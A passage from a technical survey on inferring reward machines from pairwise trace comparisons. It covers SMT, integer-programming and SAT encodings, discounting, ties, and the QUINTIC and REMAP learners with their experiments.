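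Ferreira and colleagues also tested what the intermediate variables contribute by comparing the recursive version with a baseline that wrote out the whole calculation separately for each trace. With two labels, the baseline learned automata with numerical weights of at most two states within the time and memory limits, while the recursive version reached six. The recursive version has more variables and equations, but traces with common parts share them.

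With one state, the equations give ρ(ab) = r(1,a) + r(1,b) and ρ(ba) = r(1,b) + r(1,a). The first comparison again reduces to 0 ≥ 1, and the solver returns "unsatisfiable". With two states, it can return the machine above:

| Prefix | State | Last reward | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 1 | none | 0 |
| a | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| ab | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| aba | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| abab | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ba | 2 | 0 | 0 |

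The comparisons hold with differences of exactly 1, since 1 − 0 = 1 and 2 − 1 = 1. Two states are therefore the minimum for these answers without discounting.

### The SMT form

An SMT solver can use the constraints as they are. The x and y variables are Boolean, the rewards and return variables are rational numbers, and the theory is linear rational arithmetic. The solver's Boolean part assigns states to the prefixes, which activates one equation per edge, and its arithmetic part checks whether any rewards satisfy those equations and the comparisons. If none do, the arithmetic part finds a combination of constraints whose variables cancel, leaving a contradiction such as 0 ≥ 1. This combination is another form of the vector y from Gordan's theorem. The solver then adds a clause that rules out the combination of state assignments behind the contradiction, which can exclude many transition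 tables at once.

In the one-state example, the conflict uses only the four equations along ab and ba. With more states, the same conflict arises whenever the prefixes a and b both return to the start state, whatever happens elsewhere in the machine. A single learned clause can rule out all those machines.

### The integer-programming form

A mixed-integer programme has no "if … then", so each conditional equation becomes two inequalities with a large constant M:

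ρ(vσ) − ρ(v) − r(i,σ) ≤ M(1 − x(v,i))
ρ(vσ) − ρ(v) − r(i,σ) ≥ −M(1 − x(v,i)).

If x(v,i) = 1, both right-hand sides are zero and the equation must hold. If x(v,i) = 0, the inequalities should exclude nothing, so M must be at least as large as the left-hand side can get. Suppose every reward lies between −B and B. The difference ρ(vσ) − ρ(v) is always one of the rewards, so it lies in the same range, and the left-hand side lies between −2B and 2B. M = 2B is therefore enough for traces of any length. Bounding the returns themselves would require an M that grows with trace length, because a trace of length L can return as much as LB.

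Keeping M small helps the solver. Mixed-integer solvers begin by letting the 0–1 variables take fractional values, so after the first label, a relaxed solution can put a prefix half in one state and half in another. Each equation then has slack of M/2 = B, which lets the return variables move a long way whatever the rewards are. The solver has to fix many x variables before the equations rule anything out. Rounding also adds slack: if M is a million and the solver accepts 0.999999 as a 1, the slack is 1, which is the whole margin of a comparison.

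The programme therefore needs a finite B even when the user has no bound in mind. With d = n|Σ| rewards and traces of length at most L, Cramer's rule shows that if a transition table has any undiscounted solution, it has one whose rewards are integers of absolute value at most d!·Lᵈ. Setting B to this value therefore excludes no transition table that has an undiscounted solution. For the running example with two states, this bound is 4!·4⁴ = 6,144, although rewards of 0 and 1 are enough. In practice a user would pick a much smaller B and accept that infeasibility only rules out machines whose rewards are within that bound.

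*Detecting Hidden Triggers* (Hyde and Santos, 2024) gives an integer programme for minimal reward machines that doesn't need these inequalities, because the learner observes the rewards. It has a binary variable for each step of each trace and each pair of states, which is true if the step moves the machine from the first state to the second. Constraints make consecutive steps join up, keep the transitions deterministic and allow each transition to give only one of the observed rewards. The search begins at two states and adds one whenever the programme is infeasible. Using comparisons would mean replacing the constraints on observed rewards with return variables. Even with observed rewards, the method timed out on a 5 × 5 grid task with five phases when *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* tested it. That paper's own method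 solved the task in 56.1 seconds.

An integer programme can also tolerate wrong answers. Each comparison gets a binary variable z, its constraint becomes ρ(w) − ρ(w′) ≥ 1 − M′(1 − z), and the programme maximises the number of z's that equal 1. Here M′ does depend on trace length, because it must cover the largest possible gap between the returns of two whole traces. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) uses the same objective with a fixed set of comparisons, but it learns the weights in a temporal-logic formula that an expert has already written and does not search for the structure of the task.

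They tested it on finishing orders from the Formula 1 race at Monza, training on three years and predicting the 2025 result. With cars that failed to start or finish included, the learned weights put 85.3% of pairs in the right order, compared with an average of 78.8% for weights found by random sampling. With those cars excluded, random sampling did slightly better, at 82.5% against 81.7%. The solver had a four-hour limit, so its solutions may not have been optimal even on the training data.

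### The SAT form

A plain SAT solver handles only Boolean variables, so the rewards must come from a finite set and the encoding must add them in binary. Suppose the rewards are 0 and 1. Each pair of state i and label σ gets one Boolean variable r(i,σ) for its reward, and each tree edge gets a variable g(vσ) for the reward on that edge. For every state i, two clauses make g(vσ) equal to r(i,σ) whenever x(v,i) is true.

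Each return variable is encoded as a row of bits. Three bits are enough in the running example, where no trace has more than four labels and so no return exceeds 4. On each tree edge, a standard adder computes ρ(vσ) from ρ(v) and g(vσ), one bit at a time from the right. Each position has two input bits and a carry. The result bit is 1 if an odd number of these three bits are 1, and the next carry is 1 if at least two are. In the solution above, ba has return 000, ab has 001 and abab has 010. For w ≻ w′, the encoding requires the leftmost bit where the two returns differ to be 1 for w.

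Too few bits would make large sums wrap round to small ones, and the solver could then satisfy a comparison that the true returns violate. Adding a large enough constant to every reward makes negative rewards positive, but it raises the return of a long trace by more than that of a short one, which can reverse a comparison. The encoding should use signed binary numbers, or subtract the constant once per label before it compares the returns.

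An "unsatisfiable" result here applies only to the chosen reward set. In the earlier example with aa ≻ ab and bc ≻ cc, rewards of 0 and 1 require two states, while rewards of 0, 1 and 2 require only one. The bound of d!·Lᵈ gives a finite set that is always large enough, but adders wide enough for it would make the formula disproportionately large for the problem.

Binary arithmetic may not be faster than a solver's built-in arithmetic, even for small numbers. Ferreira and colleagues compared the two for automata with weights up to 100. The version using fixed-length rows of bits ran out of time or memory on 121 benchmarks, compared with 15 for the version using linear integer arithmetic. Their problem differs from this one because their automata are nondeterministic and the learner receives exact values. Still, their result is a reason to try the SMT form first unless the reward set is very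 small.

### Ties

If the teacher judges two traces tied, the natural constraint is ρ(w) = ρ(w′). Hsiung and colleagues use the same constraint in QUINTIC, an SMT-based learner that chooses its own comparisons. Rescaling the rewards preserves equalities, so the argument for the margin still holds. In Gordan's theorem, a balanced combination may also include tied pairs, in either direction. In the check for cycles, tied traces count as a single trace.

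Exact equality is a strict requirement for a human teacher, who may say "about the same" when the returns differ a little. A looser constraint is |ρ(w) − ρ(w′)| ≤ τ, with τ below the margin of 1. Only the ratio of τ to the margin matters, since rescaling the rewards multiplies both by the same factor. With τ = 0.2, every strict preference must correspond to a gap at least five times as large as any gap the teacher overlooked.

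### Discounting

A known discount factor keeps the problem linear. A transition used at step t counts γᵗ⁻¹ instead of 1, and the conditional equation becomes

if x(v,i), then ρ(vσ) = ρ(v) + γ^|v| r(i,σ),

where |v| is the length of v. The tree fixes this length, so γ^|v| is a constant. Late rewards do become very faint in long traces. At γ = 0.9, the hundredth step has a weight of about 0.00003, and a difference that appears only there needs a reward of roughly 34,000 to reach a margin of 1. An SMT solver can handle such numbers exactly, but a floating-point solver may not.

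Discounting can also change the size of the smallest machine. In the running example, one state was not enough because ab and ba contain the same labels. With γ below 1, the order of the labels can affect the return even in a one-state machine, because earlier rewards are discounted less. At γ = 0.9, a machine that gives a reward of 10 for every a and nothing for b has returns of 10 for ab, 9 for ba and 18.1 for abab. It satisfies both comparisons with a margin of at least 1, so the smallest machine has one state instead of two.

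However, this machine is a bad one because, with a as coffee and b as the office, it rewards the robot for picking up coffee as early and as often as possible. Under it, the trace aa has a return of 19, which is higher than the return of abab, a trace with two deliveries. The two-state machine, which rewards a b after an a, would give aa no reward. Both machines fit the teacher's answers under their own discount factors, but only the larger one rewards delivering coffee.

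An unknown γ makes the problem harder, because the equations then multiply powers of γ by unknown rewards. An algorithm for nonlinear real arithmetic can decide such formulas in principle. Ferreira and colleagues mention this theory as a way to extend their method to real-valued weights, but they did not test it, and they note that linear encodings tend to perform better. Karagulle and colleagues remove products from their programme by taking logarithms, which works because their formulas combine weights only through multiplication, minimum and maximum. This method doesn't work for returns, because returns are sums and the logarithm of a sum can't be split into the logarithms of its terms.

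A learner could instead try several fixed values of γ and solve a linear problem for each. If they all fail, a value in between might still work. More seriously, a search that can choose γ may attribute the teacher's preferences to impatience when they actually come from the order of the task's steps, as in the coffee example. It is safer to fix γ at the value the reinforcement learner will use in training.

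### Compared with learning from noisy rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2022) contains the nearest published encoding with real-valued rewards. A *stochastic reward machine* draws the reward for each transition from a distribution with a limited range. In the paper's mining task, an agent receives between 0.8 and 1.2 for bringing gold to market and between 0.9 and 1.3 for bringing platinum, depending on prices and purity. An ordinary reward-machine learner treats every fluctuation in reward as a difference in the task, so it infers larger and larger machines.

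Corazza and colleagues assume that the noise never exceeds a known bound ε and let o(i,σ) be the unknown average reward for label σ in state i. If the agent observed reward r on the edge from v to vσ, the formula includes

if x(v,i), then |o(i,σ) − r| ≤ ε.

The rest of the encoding consists of the usual start, transition and agreement clauses, with Z3 as the solver and n increasing from 1. Each observation confines one unknown number to an interval, so two prefixes can't share a state if they receive rewards more than 2ε apart for the same label. A comparison instead constrains the difference between two sums, so it needs return variables. On the mining task, which needs a five-state machine, the method reached a good policy sooner than a baseline that replayed traces to average out the noise, while the learner of Xu and colleagues timed out. With the noise removed, all three did equally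 well.

The solutions are not unique in either setting. Corazza and colleagues choose among them after the solver has found the transitions. They collect all the rewards observed on each transition and set that transition's average reward to the midpoint between the largest and the smallest. A learner with only comparisons has no observed rewards. It could maximise the smallest margin within a fixed bound on the rewards, but this is a convention and not an estimate of anything the teacher said.

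The repair step in Corazza and colleagues' algorithm transfers more easily to comparisons. When a new trace contradicts the current machine, the algorithm first tries to adjust the rewards while keeping the transitions, and it searches for a new structure only if that fails. With comparisons, adjusting the rewards is the linear problem with known transitions, which needs no Boolean search and takes little compute to solve. If that problem has a solution, the repaired machine is still minimal.

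## An SMT learner for summed rewards

A fixed list of comparisons can be consistent with many reward machines. A learner that chooses which pairs of traces the teacher compares can rule out more of them. QUINTIC, which Hsiung and colleagues built on the solver Z3, is such a learner. It first works out which single-step rewards are equal, then infers the states from the pattern of equal rewards, whereas the encoding for fixed data solves for states and rewards together.

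### A table of unknown rewards

The method adapts L*, Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning pass/fail automata. L* keeps a table with prefixes as rows and suffixes as columns. The cell in row s and column e holds the teacher's verdict on the trace se (s followed by e). If two rows agree in every column, L* treats their prefixes as leading to the same state.

Comparing two traces doesn't provide a value for a table cell, so QUINTIC fills the cell with a variable. The variable T(w) stands for the reward on the last step of trace w. The trace ab, for example, appears both in row a under column b and in row ab under the empty suffix, so both cells hold T(ab). The learner keeps the constraints on these variables in a separate list.

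QUINTIC learns Moore machines, so each reward is attached to the state reached. With summed rewards, the start state has reward 0. The two-state machine from the earlier sections, which gives a reward of 1 whenever b immediately follows a, needs three states as a Moore machine.

| State | Reward on arrival | on a | on b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 0 | go to 2 | stay in 1 |
| 2 (last label was a) | 0 | stay in 2 | go to 3 |
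| 3 (just delivered) | 1 | go to 2 | go to 1 |

The learner can build a machine from its table once the table meets three conditions:

- It is *unified*: one representative stands in for each group of equal variables.
- It is *closed*: extending any state's prefix by one label gives a row that already belongs to some state.
- It is *consistent*: if two prefixes have equal rows, their rows stay equal after any further label.

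Closedness ensures that every transition has a target state, and consistency ensures that this target is unique. When either condition fails, the learner adds a row or a column and makes more comparison queries.

### From answers to constraints

The learner must be given in advance the rule that the teacher uses to combine rewards into a value. Hsiung and colleagues support four such rules, each defined recursively.

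| Value of a trace | Definition | Value of the empty trace |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Val(sσ) = Val(s) + T(sσ) | 0 |
| Discounted sum | Val(sσ) = Val(s) + γ^\|sσ\| T(sσ) | 0 |
| Product | Val(sσ) = Val(s) · T(sσ) | 1 |
| Final class | Val(s) = T(s) | T(ε) |

The discounted version weights the first reward by γ, whereas the return defined earlier weights it by 1. This multiplies every return by γ, so no comparison changes. The final-class version uses only the last output, so QUINTIC also covers the final-outcome reading.

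Each answer becomes a constraint when the learner unrolls the definition on both sides. In the paper's example with sums, the hidden machine gives a a value of 1, b a value of 3, aa a value of 2, and both ba and bb a value of 8. The answer that b beats aa adds

T(b) > T(a) + T(aa).

The tie between ba and bb adds the constraint T(b) + T(ba) = T(b) + T(bb), so T(ba) = T(bb). Unrolling a trace requires a variable for each of its prefixes, so whenever the learner adds a suffix as a column, it must also add that suffix's prefixes, which makes its tables larger.

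### When comparisons leave two rewards unresolved

To decide whether two rows are equal, the learner has to know whether single-step rewards are equal. With undiscounted sums, a single-step reward is the difference between two returns, T(sσ) = Val(sσ) − Val(s). Subtracting the same expression for another step, from s′ to s′σ′, gives

T(sσ) − T(s′σ′) = [Val(sσ) + Val(s′)] − [Val(s′σ′) + Val(s)].

The sign of the right-hand side shows which reward is larger. But the teacher compares single traces, not sums of two returns, so the learner has to infer the sign from differences between pairs of traces. The learner can group the terms in two ways.

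One grouping is [Val(sσ) − Val(s′σ′)] − [Val(s) − Val(s′)]. The teacher can give the sign of each bracket by comparing the two extended traces and then the two prefixes. If the prefixes tie, the extended trace with the higher value has the larger last reward. If s′ is the better prefix but sσ is the better extended trace, the last reward in sσ must be larger than the last reward in s′σ′. The grouping doesn't determine which reward is larger when both brackets are positive or both are negative, because the difference between two numbers of the same sign can have either sign.

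The other grouping is [Val(sσ) − Val(s)] − [Val(s′σ′) − Val(s′)]. Each bracket equals one of the two rewards, so comparing each trace with its own prefix shows whether each reward is positive, zero or negative. The signs determine how the two rewards compare unless both are positive or both are negative.

Suppose s is worth 3 and s′ is worth 1. In one case the next rewards are 1 and 2, and in the other they are 2 and 1.

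| Comparison | Rewards 1 and 2 | Rewards 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| s against s′ | 3 > 1 | 3 > 1 |
| sσ against s′σ′ | 4 > 3 | 5 > 2 |
| sσ against s | 4 > 3 | 5 > 3 |
| s′σ′ against s′ | 3 > 1 | 2 > 1 |

The four answers are the same in both cases, although the larger reward is on a different side. They would also be the same if both rewards were 1.

A fifth comparison, between s and s′σ′, separates the two cases in the table, because s ties with s′σ′ in one and is preferred in the other. This depends on the numbers, though. If s is worth 10 instead of 3, even a complete ranking of the four traces does not separate the cases, because the order from worst to best is s′, s′σ′, s, sσ in both. The returns, in that order, are 1, 3, 10 and 11 in one case and 1, 2, 10 and 12 in the other.

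These rules can therefore confirm that two rewards are equal only if both are zero, or if the two prefixes tie and the extended traces also tie. Equal, nonzero rewards that follow prefixes with different returns always stay unresolved.

Discounting leaves more pairs undetermined. The rules still hold when s and s′ have the same length, because both rewards are multiplied by the same power of γ. When the lengths differ, the first grouping compares rewards with different weights, so the learner can rely only on their signs. Products of positive outputs follow the same rules as sums, with 1 replacing 0 as the neutral output. Final classes avoid the problem because comparing two traces directly compares their last outputs.

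### A run on the delivery example

Suppose the target is the three-state delivery machine. The learner begins with the empty prefix and its extensions a and b. The teacher judges all three tied, so the rewards for a and b are both 0, and the learner proposes a one-state machine that gives 0 reward on every transition. The teacher rejects it, returns the trace ab and reports that its value is 1.

The learner adds ab and its prefixes as rows. The prefixes ε and a now have the same row, but a further b yields zero reward after ε and a positive reward after a. The table is inconsistent, so the learner adds a column for b. We write p for T(ab) and q for T(abab).

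| Prefix | Reward on its last step | Reward on a further b |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | p |
| ab | p | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0 |
| aa | 0 | p |
| aba | 0 | q |
| abb | 0 | 0 |

The rules determine every entry except how p compares with q. The reward on the last step of aab equals p because a ties with aa and ab ties with aab. We also know that aba is worth more than a, that abab is worth more than ab, and that p and q are both positive, but these facts don't determine whether the second delivery gives as much reward as the first.

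No further comparison would help. A machine that gives a reward of 1 for the first delivery and 2 for each later one returns 2k − 1 after k ≥ 1 deliveries, while the original machine returns k. Both rank traces by the number of deliveries, so every comparison has the same result under either machine. Yet the second machine must track whether a delivery has already happened, and it needs six states as a Moore machine.

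### Conjecturing equalities

QUINTIC guesses that the variables in each unresolved pair are equal where the constraints allow it. It gives Z3 the collected constraints as hard conditions and adds a soft condition vᵢ = vⱼ for each unresolved pair, with the MaxSMT objective of satisfying as many soft conditions as possible. More equal variables usually mean more equal rows, and so fewer states. Hsiung and colleagues present this objective as a greedy guide towards small machines, and their minimality claim does not depend on it.

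In the delivery example, the solver can set q = p. Row aba then matches row a, the table is closed and consistent, and the result is the three-state machine. The teacher has said that ab is worth 1, so p must be 1, and the teacher accepts the machine.

If the target is instead the six-state machine, the same conjecture fails. The teacher might return abab with the value 3, which forces q to be 2 while p is 1. The learner then withdraws the conjecture and requests another from the solver. Because p and q differ, aba no longer matches any state's row, so the learner must expand the table and compare more traces.

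The equalities behind a rejected machine may still be true. The first proposal in the example relied on T(a) and T(b) both being 0, which was correct, but it failed because the table was too small to show that a and ε lead to different states. So when a set of equalities fails in a table with m variables, QUINTIC records that the set can hold only in a table with more than m variables. Once every set of equalities for m variables has failed, the table has to grow.

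### Deepening the search

The learner alternates between conjecturing equalities and expanding the table. A wrong conjecture can expand the table, which creates new variables that require new conjectures, and this chain could continue forever. QUINTIC therefore uses *iterative deepening*, which explores all chains up to a fixed length before it allows longer ones. Each conjecture uses one unit of a budget, and each backtrack restores one. If no chain within the budget leads to the correct machine, the learner discards them all, raises the budget by one and starts again.

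Hsiung and colleagues use this to prove that the search is complete, meaning that it eventually reaches the correct machine. A finite table allows only finitely many ways to group its variables, but for each set of transitions the learner also submits permitted reward assignments to the teacher until one succeeds or none remain. The algorithm takes a finite output alphabet as input, which limits the number of assignments to try. If any rational number could be a reward and the teacher ruled out only one value at a time, this step might never finish.

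The budget limits the number of conjectures, not the number of states. A single counterexample can add several prefixes, as ab did when it took the delivery machine from one state to three. Another step may add columns but no states. A short chain could therefore lead to a large machine. The upward search for fixed data, by contrast, allows another state only after proving that no machine of the current size fits.

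The published proof of minimality nevertheless appeals to the shortest chain. According to the proof, every table matching the target produces the same machine once duplicate rows become a single state, and QUINTIC reaches the nearest such table. The length of the chain is irrelevant to this argument, because if all matching tables produce the same smallest machine, a longer chain would produce it too.

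A more direct argument starts from the teacher's final approval. The teacher accepts a machine only if it gives the right return for every trace. Each single-step reward is a difference between two returns, so it must be right as well. If two states have different rows, some suffix gives a different last reward when run from each, and no machine with the correct returns could merge them. The accepted machine is therefore the smallest Moore machine with those returns. This argument requires different groups of variables to have different numerical values in the accepted machine. Otherwise two rows could differ only in their variable names, a case the published proof does not address.

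By this argument, minimality comes from the exact equivalence query, while iterative deepening ensures that the search finishes. This sense of minimality is also narrower than the one used for fixed data. If the teacher's target is the six-state delivery machine, QUINTIC should return six states, even though a three-state machine agrees with every comparison.

### Experiments

Hsiung and colleagues tested QUINTIC on 25 target automata with different alphabets and numbers of states, using all four value functions. A program played the teacher and checked each proposal by comparing its transitions and outputs with the target's. They tested four variants, combining either *strong* or *weak* feedback with or without a second MaxSMT objective. Strong feedback gives the correct value of the counterexample, while weak feedback indicates only that the proposed value is wrong. The second objective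 ranks closed and consistent tables first, then closed but inconsistent tables, then the rest, with fewer states ranking higher within each group. Each variant ran 100 times on every target.

QUINTIC learned all 25 targets. The baseline was REMAP, a learner for the final-outcome reading that never has to guess equalities. On average, QUINTIC needed at least as many comparisons as REMAP because its tables are larger. It also generally collected many more inequalities, because wrong conjectures lead to unnecessary expansions. On the non-trivial targets, it needed more solver time than REMAP under every value function, including final classes.

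For some discounted targets, the MaxSMT objective had at least 1,000 terms, one for each unresolved pair, yet the learner typically made fewer than 50 conjectures. The objective therefore seems to guide the search well, at least on these targets, but solving it could still take a long time. The charts of total solver time run to 6 milliseconds for the smallest target and 25 minutes for the most demanding one. For the latter, the chart of comparisons runs to 1,500, which is manageable for a program but a lot to ask of a person.

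Products and discounted sums were the hardest to learn, and they generally left the most pairs unresolved. Sums, discounted sums and final classes need only linear arithmetic. Products multiply unknown outputs together, so Z3 has to use a more computationally demanding solver for nonlinear arithmetic. Taking logarithms would turn the products into sums, but Z3 does not support the functions this requires.

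Strong feedback tended to reduce solver time but did not consistently reduce the number of conjectures. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that knowing a trace's exact value does not necessarily leave fewer solutions than knowing one value it cannot have. The second objective slightly reduced the numbers of variables, conjectures, unresolved pairs and inequalities, but solving two objectives took longer than solving one.

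Two ablations removed parts of the algorithm. Without iterative deepening, QUINTIC still learned all 25 targets with sums, discounted sums and final classes. With products, it failed to terminate on some targets because it kept expanding the table indefinitely. The second objective, which favours closed tables, did not prevent this. These results fit the view that iterative deepening matters for termination but not for machine size.

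The other ablation kept iterative deepening but stopped the learner from adding the prefixes of counterexamples to its table. The learner could still detect that the table was too small, but it then added the shortest missing trace, whether or not that trace was relevant. This required more MaxSMT solves, and the number varied more between runs. Some targets, including a crafting task, became infeasible because the learner ran out of memory. The search remains complete in theory without the prefixes, but in practice QUINTIC relies on them to find relevant traces.

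### The numbers in the equivalence queries

Besides comparisons, QUINTIC uses numerical information from its equivalence queries. In the paper's example with sums, the learner proposes a machine that gives ba a value of 6 when the correct value is 8. Strong feedback adds the constraint Val(ba) = 8, and weak feedback adds Val(ba) ≠ 6. The learner stores these as constraints on returns because their implications for individual rewards depend on the transitions. For example, if a later hypothesis sends ba to the same state as a, the strong constraint becomes T(b) + T(a) = 8.

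Even weak feedback requires a teacher who knows the numerical rewards. Doubling every reward in a correct machine leaves all comparisons unchanged, but QUINTIC's teacher would reject the doubled machine. Likewise, only a numerical answer can distinguish the two delivery machines. A person who can rank runs but not score them could not answer these queries, although one reason for using comparisons was to avoid scoring.

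Such a person could reject a machine for ranking some pair of traces wrongly. Hsiung and colleagues define this weaker test as *order-respecting equivalence* in the REMAP paper, but they focus on exact equivalence. The three-state delivery machine would pass the weaker test even if the teacher had the six-state one in mind. The argument for minimality would no longer apply, because the ranking does not determine the returns, and so does not determine the single-step rewards that distinguish states.

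## Reading a comparison as a ranking of final outcomes

A learner that reads each comparison as one between total rewards must infer the single-step rewards, and some of these remain undetermined however many pairs the teacher compares. This problem goes away if the teacher compares only how the two traces ended. Here, every state of a Moore machine has an output, and v ≻ w means that v ends in a state with a higher output than w does.

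People plausibly judge many episodes by their final outcome. Hsiung and colleagues suggest sorting program executions, vehicle manoeuvres or human-robot interactions into ordered classes such as safe, risky, dangerous and fatal. Someone who ranks a fatal crash below a near miss has probably not added up the safe kilometres before each. If every safe kilometre earned a reward, the total from a long enough drive could outweigh the penalty for the crash.

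The final outcome is the state the machine ends in, which can depend on more than the last event because a state can record anything about the trace that fits in a finite memory. In the office task, the traces "coffee, office", "decoration, coffee, office" and "office" all end with the same label, but a machine can put them in three states: delivered with nothing broken, delivered with something broken, and not delivered.

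### The constraint

The variable x(v,i) from the shared clauses is true if trace v ends in state i. A comparison v ≻ w adds, for every pair of states i and j,

if x(v,i) and x(w,j), then output(i) > output(j).

When i and j are the same state, the conclusion is false, so the condition reduces to ¬x(v,i) ∨ ¬x(w,i). The two traces in a strict comparison must therefore end in different states. A tie requires only that output(i) = output(j), so tied traces can end in the same state or in different states with equal outputs.

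Only the order of the outputs matters, so a plain SAT solver can handle the constraint without any arithmetic. Let g(i,j) be true if state i has a higher output than state j. Two kinds of clause make g a proper ranking with ties:

- ¬g(i,j) ∨ ¬g(j,i): two states cannot each outrank the other.
- ¬g(i,k) ∨ g(i,j) ∨ g(j,k): if i outranks k, then every state j is below i or above k.

Any solution sorts the states into levels, and the level numbers can serve as outputs. The comparison v ≻ w becomes the clause ¬x(v,i) ∨ ¬x(w,j) ∨ g(i,j) for each pair of states i and j, which gives n² clauses for a machine with n states. A tie needs twice as many, to rule out both g(i,j) and g(j,i). The encoding uses neither running totals nor the discount factor.

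The comparisons don't determine the size of the outputs. For example, changing the outputs from 0, 1 and 2 to 0, 1 and 100 leaves the result of every comparison the same.

### A lower bound from chains

Suppose the comparisons contain a chain t₁ ≻ t₂ ≻ … ≻ tₖ. The final outputs of these traces strictly decrease from t₁ to tₖ, so no two of the traces can end in the same state. The machine therefore needs at least k states, and the search can start at n = k.

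To find the longest chain, the learner treats tied traces as one point, draws an arrow for each strict comparison and looks for the longest path. If the graph has no cycles, this takes time proportional to its size, and the search for a reward machine is sure to end, as on the summed-reward reading. The similar shortcut for pass/fail data was harder to use because it required a large set of mutually conflicting prefixes, and the largest such set is hard to find.

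The bound can be too low. Suppose the teacher judges ε, a and aa tied and prefers aaa to aa. The longest chain has two traces, but the machine needs four states. If any two of ε, a and aa shared a state, adding the same number of a's to both would give the same output. But adding enough to turn the longer one into aaa would leave the other shorter, and every shorter trace must have a lower output than aaa. So ε, a and aa need three separate states, and aaa needs a fourth because its output is higher.

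In the running example, the two answers form the chain abab ≻ ab ≻ ba, so at least three states are necessary. Three are also enough:

| State | Output | on a | on b |
|---|---|---|---|
| q0 (start) | 0 | go to q1 | go to q2 |
| q1 | 1 | go to q0 | stay in q1 |
| q2 | 2 | go to q0 | anywhere |

The trace ab moves from q0 to q1 on a and stays in q1 on b. The trace abab continues from there, returning to q0 on the second a and ending in q2 on the second b. The trace ba moves from q0 to q2 and back to q0. The final outputs are 2 for abab, 1 for ab and 0 for ba.

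This machine doesn't match the teacher's intent, because it gives the trace b, a visit to the office without coffee, the same top output as two deliveries. It also isn't the only solution. Of the 3⁶ = 729 three-state transition tables, 68 give the three traces different end states, or 34 machines if those that differ only in state numbering are counted once.

None of the 34 machines counts deliveries. With three states and three different outputs, each output belongs to exactly one state. A machine that counted deliveries would have to give ε and a the same output, since nothing has been delivered after either, so they would share a state. Then b and ab would also share a state, although only ab delivers coffee. Distinguishing no deliveries, one delivery and at least two takes five states, because until the second delivery the machine must also track whether the robot is carrying coffee.

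### How outcomes relate to sums

Any machine that ranks traces by final output can be converted, without adding states, into one that ranks them the same way by undiscounted return. In the new machine, the reward on each transition is the output of the next state minus the output of the current one. The intermediate outputs cancel along the trace, so the return is the final output minus the output of the start state. In the example, the returns are 2 for abab, 1 for ab and 0 for ba.

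The reverse conversion can fail. The two-state delivery machine from the earlier sections returns k for k repetitions of ab, so traces with more deliveries rank higher. Under the final-outcome reading, each extra repetition lengthens the chain and requires another state, so no finite machine can represent the whole ranking.

Without discounting, the summed-reward reading is therefore more expressive than the final-outcome reading, and its smallest reward machine never has more states. But this is no reason to prefer it for a teacher who ranks final outcomes, because it also admits machines that add up rewards the teacher never considered, and the learner would need more comparisons to exclude them.

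### REMAP

REMAP, which Hsiung and colleagues first released in 2023 and revised in 2025, learns a Moore machine by choosing which traces the teacher compares. Like the later QUINTIC, it keeps a table of variables in place of known values. The variable T(w) stands for the output at the end of trace w, which is exactly what the teacher compares, so each answer is a direct constraint on two variables:

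- If v and w tie, REMAP merges T(v) and T(w) into one variable.
- If the teacher prefers v, it records T(v) > T(w).

The learner sorts the traces in its table with a randomised quicksort and merges new traces into the sorted list. Sorting determines whether the outputs of each pair are equal, so unlike QUINTIC, the learner never has to guess equalities. It also needs no more distinct variables than there are possible outputs, a number known in advance.

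REMAP then groups equal rows into states and reads the transitions from the table before it has any output values. Z3 has a much smaller task than in the encoding for fixed data. It receives the inequalities, the values revealed so far and a condition that each remaining variable must equal one of the known outputs. If the possible outputs are 0, 1 and 5 and the table has two variables with p < q, Z3 can choose (0, 1), (0, 5) or (1, 5).

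In the paper's example, the hidden machine outputs 1 for any number of a's followed by a single b, and 0 for every other trace. The teacher ranks ε and a equally and prefers b to both. The first complete table has two states, and Z3 gives them the outputs 0 and 1. This machine wrongly outputs 1 for bab, so the teacher returns bab with its true value, 0.

The learner adds bab and its prefixes to the table. The prefixes ε and ba have had equal rows so far, but adding b leads to 1 after ε and to 0 after ba. They need separate states, so the learner adds a column for b. The next proposal has three states and is correct.

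In REMAP, as in QUINTIC, prefixes with different rows need separate states. The proposed machine has exactly one state per different row, which is the minimum, so REMAP does not search upward through state counts.

Each rejected proposal gives the learner either the value of another variable or another state, so a target with n states and k possible outputs takes at most n + k − 1 equivalence queries. For a fixed alphabet and set of outputs, the number of comparisons is O(mn² ln(mn²)), where m is the length of the longest counterexample.

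### The values in the counterexamples

These guarantees rely on counterexamples that come with their true values. As with QUINTIC, someone who can only rank traces could not supply those values. Doing without them would lose less here than on the summed-reward reading, because whether two prefixes can share a state depends only on which of their extensions tie, and the ranking determines that. A smallest machine that ranked every pair of traces correctly would have the target's states and transitions, and only the numbers on the states could be wrong. The weaker, order-respecting equivalence test would therefore be enough to find the right structure.

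*PALS*, by Fishell, Kouteili and colleagues, is a more recent descendant of L* that gets counterexamples from comparisons. It learns game policies rather than reward machines. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations by simulation, to find deviations that a preference oracle ranks above the current hypothesis.

### Last outputs are not returns

REMAP learns reward machines, but its teacher compares the last outputs of two traces rather than their returns. To produce a reward machine, Hsiung and colleagues convert the Moore machine into a Mealy machine, in which each transition gives the output of the state it enters as its reward. A reinforcement learner trained on this reward machine receives one of those outputs at every step and tries to maximise their sum.

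The sum can contradict the comparisons that produced the machine. For the three-state machine in the running example, the conversion gives these rewards:

| Trace | Rewards along the trace | Last reward | Return without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| abab | 1, 1, 0, 2 | 2 | 4 |
| ab | 1, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| ba | 2, 0 | 0 | 2 |

The teacher prefers ab to ba, but their returns are equal. If q2 output 3 instead of 2, which fits the comparisons just as well, ba would have the higher return. Without discounting, setting each reward to the difference between successive outputs avoids the contradiction. With a discount factor γ, the reward should be γ times the next output minus the current one. The return of a trace of length n is then γⁿ times its final output, minus a constant. This preserves the ranking of traces of equal length but can change the ranking of traces of different lengths.

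The mismatch also affects the answers REMAP's teacher must give. In the example with bab, the machine outputs 1 on the first b and 0 on every later symbol. The teacher therefore prefers b to ba and judges ba tied with a. If b completes the task, the teacher is treating a run that finishes and takes one more step as no better than a run that never finishes. A person comparing the two whole runs would probably not judge them equal.

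### REMAP's experiments

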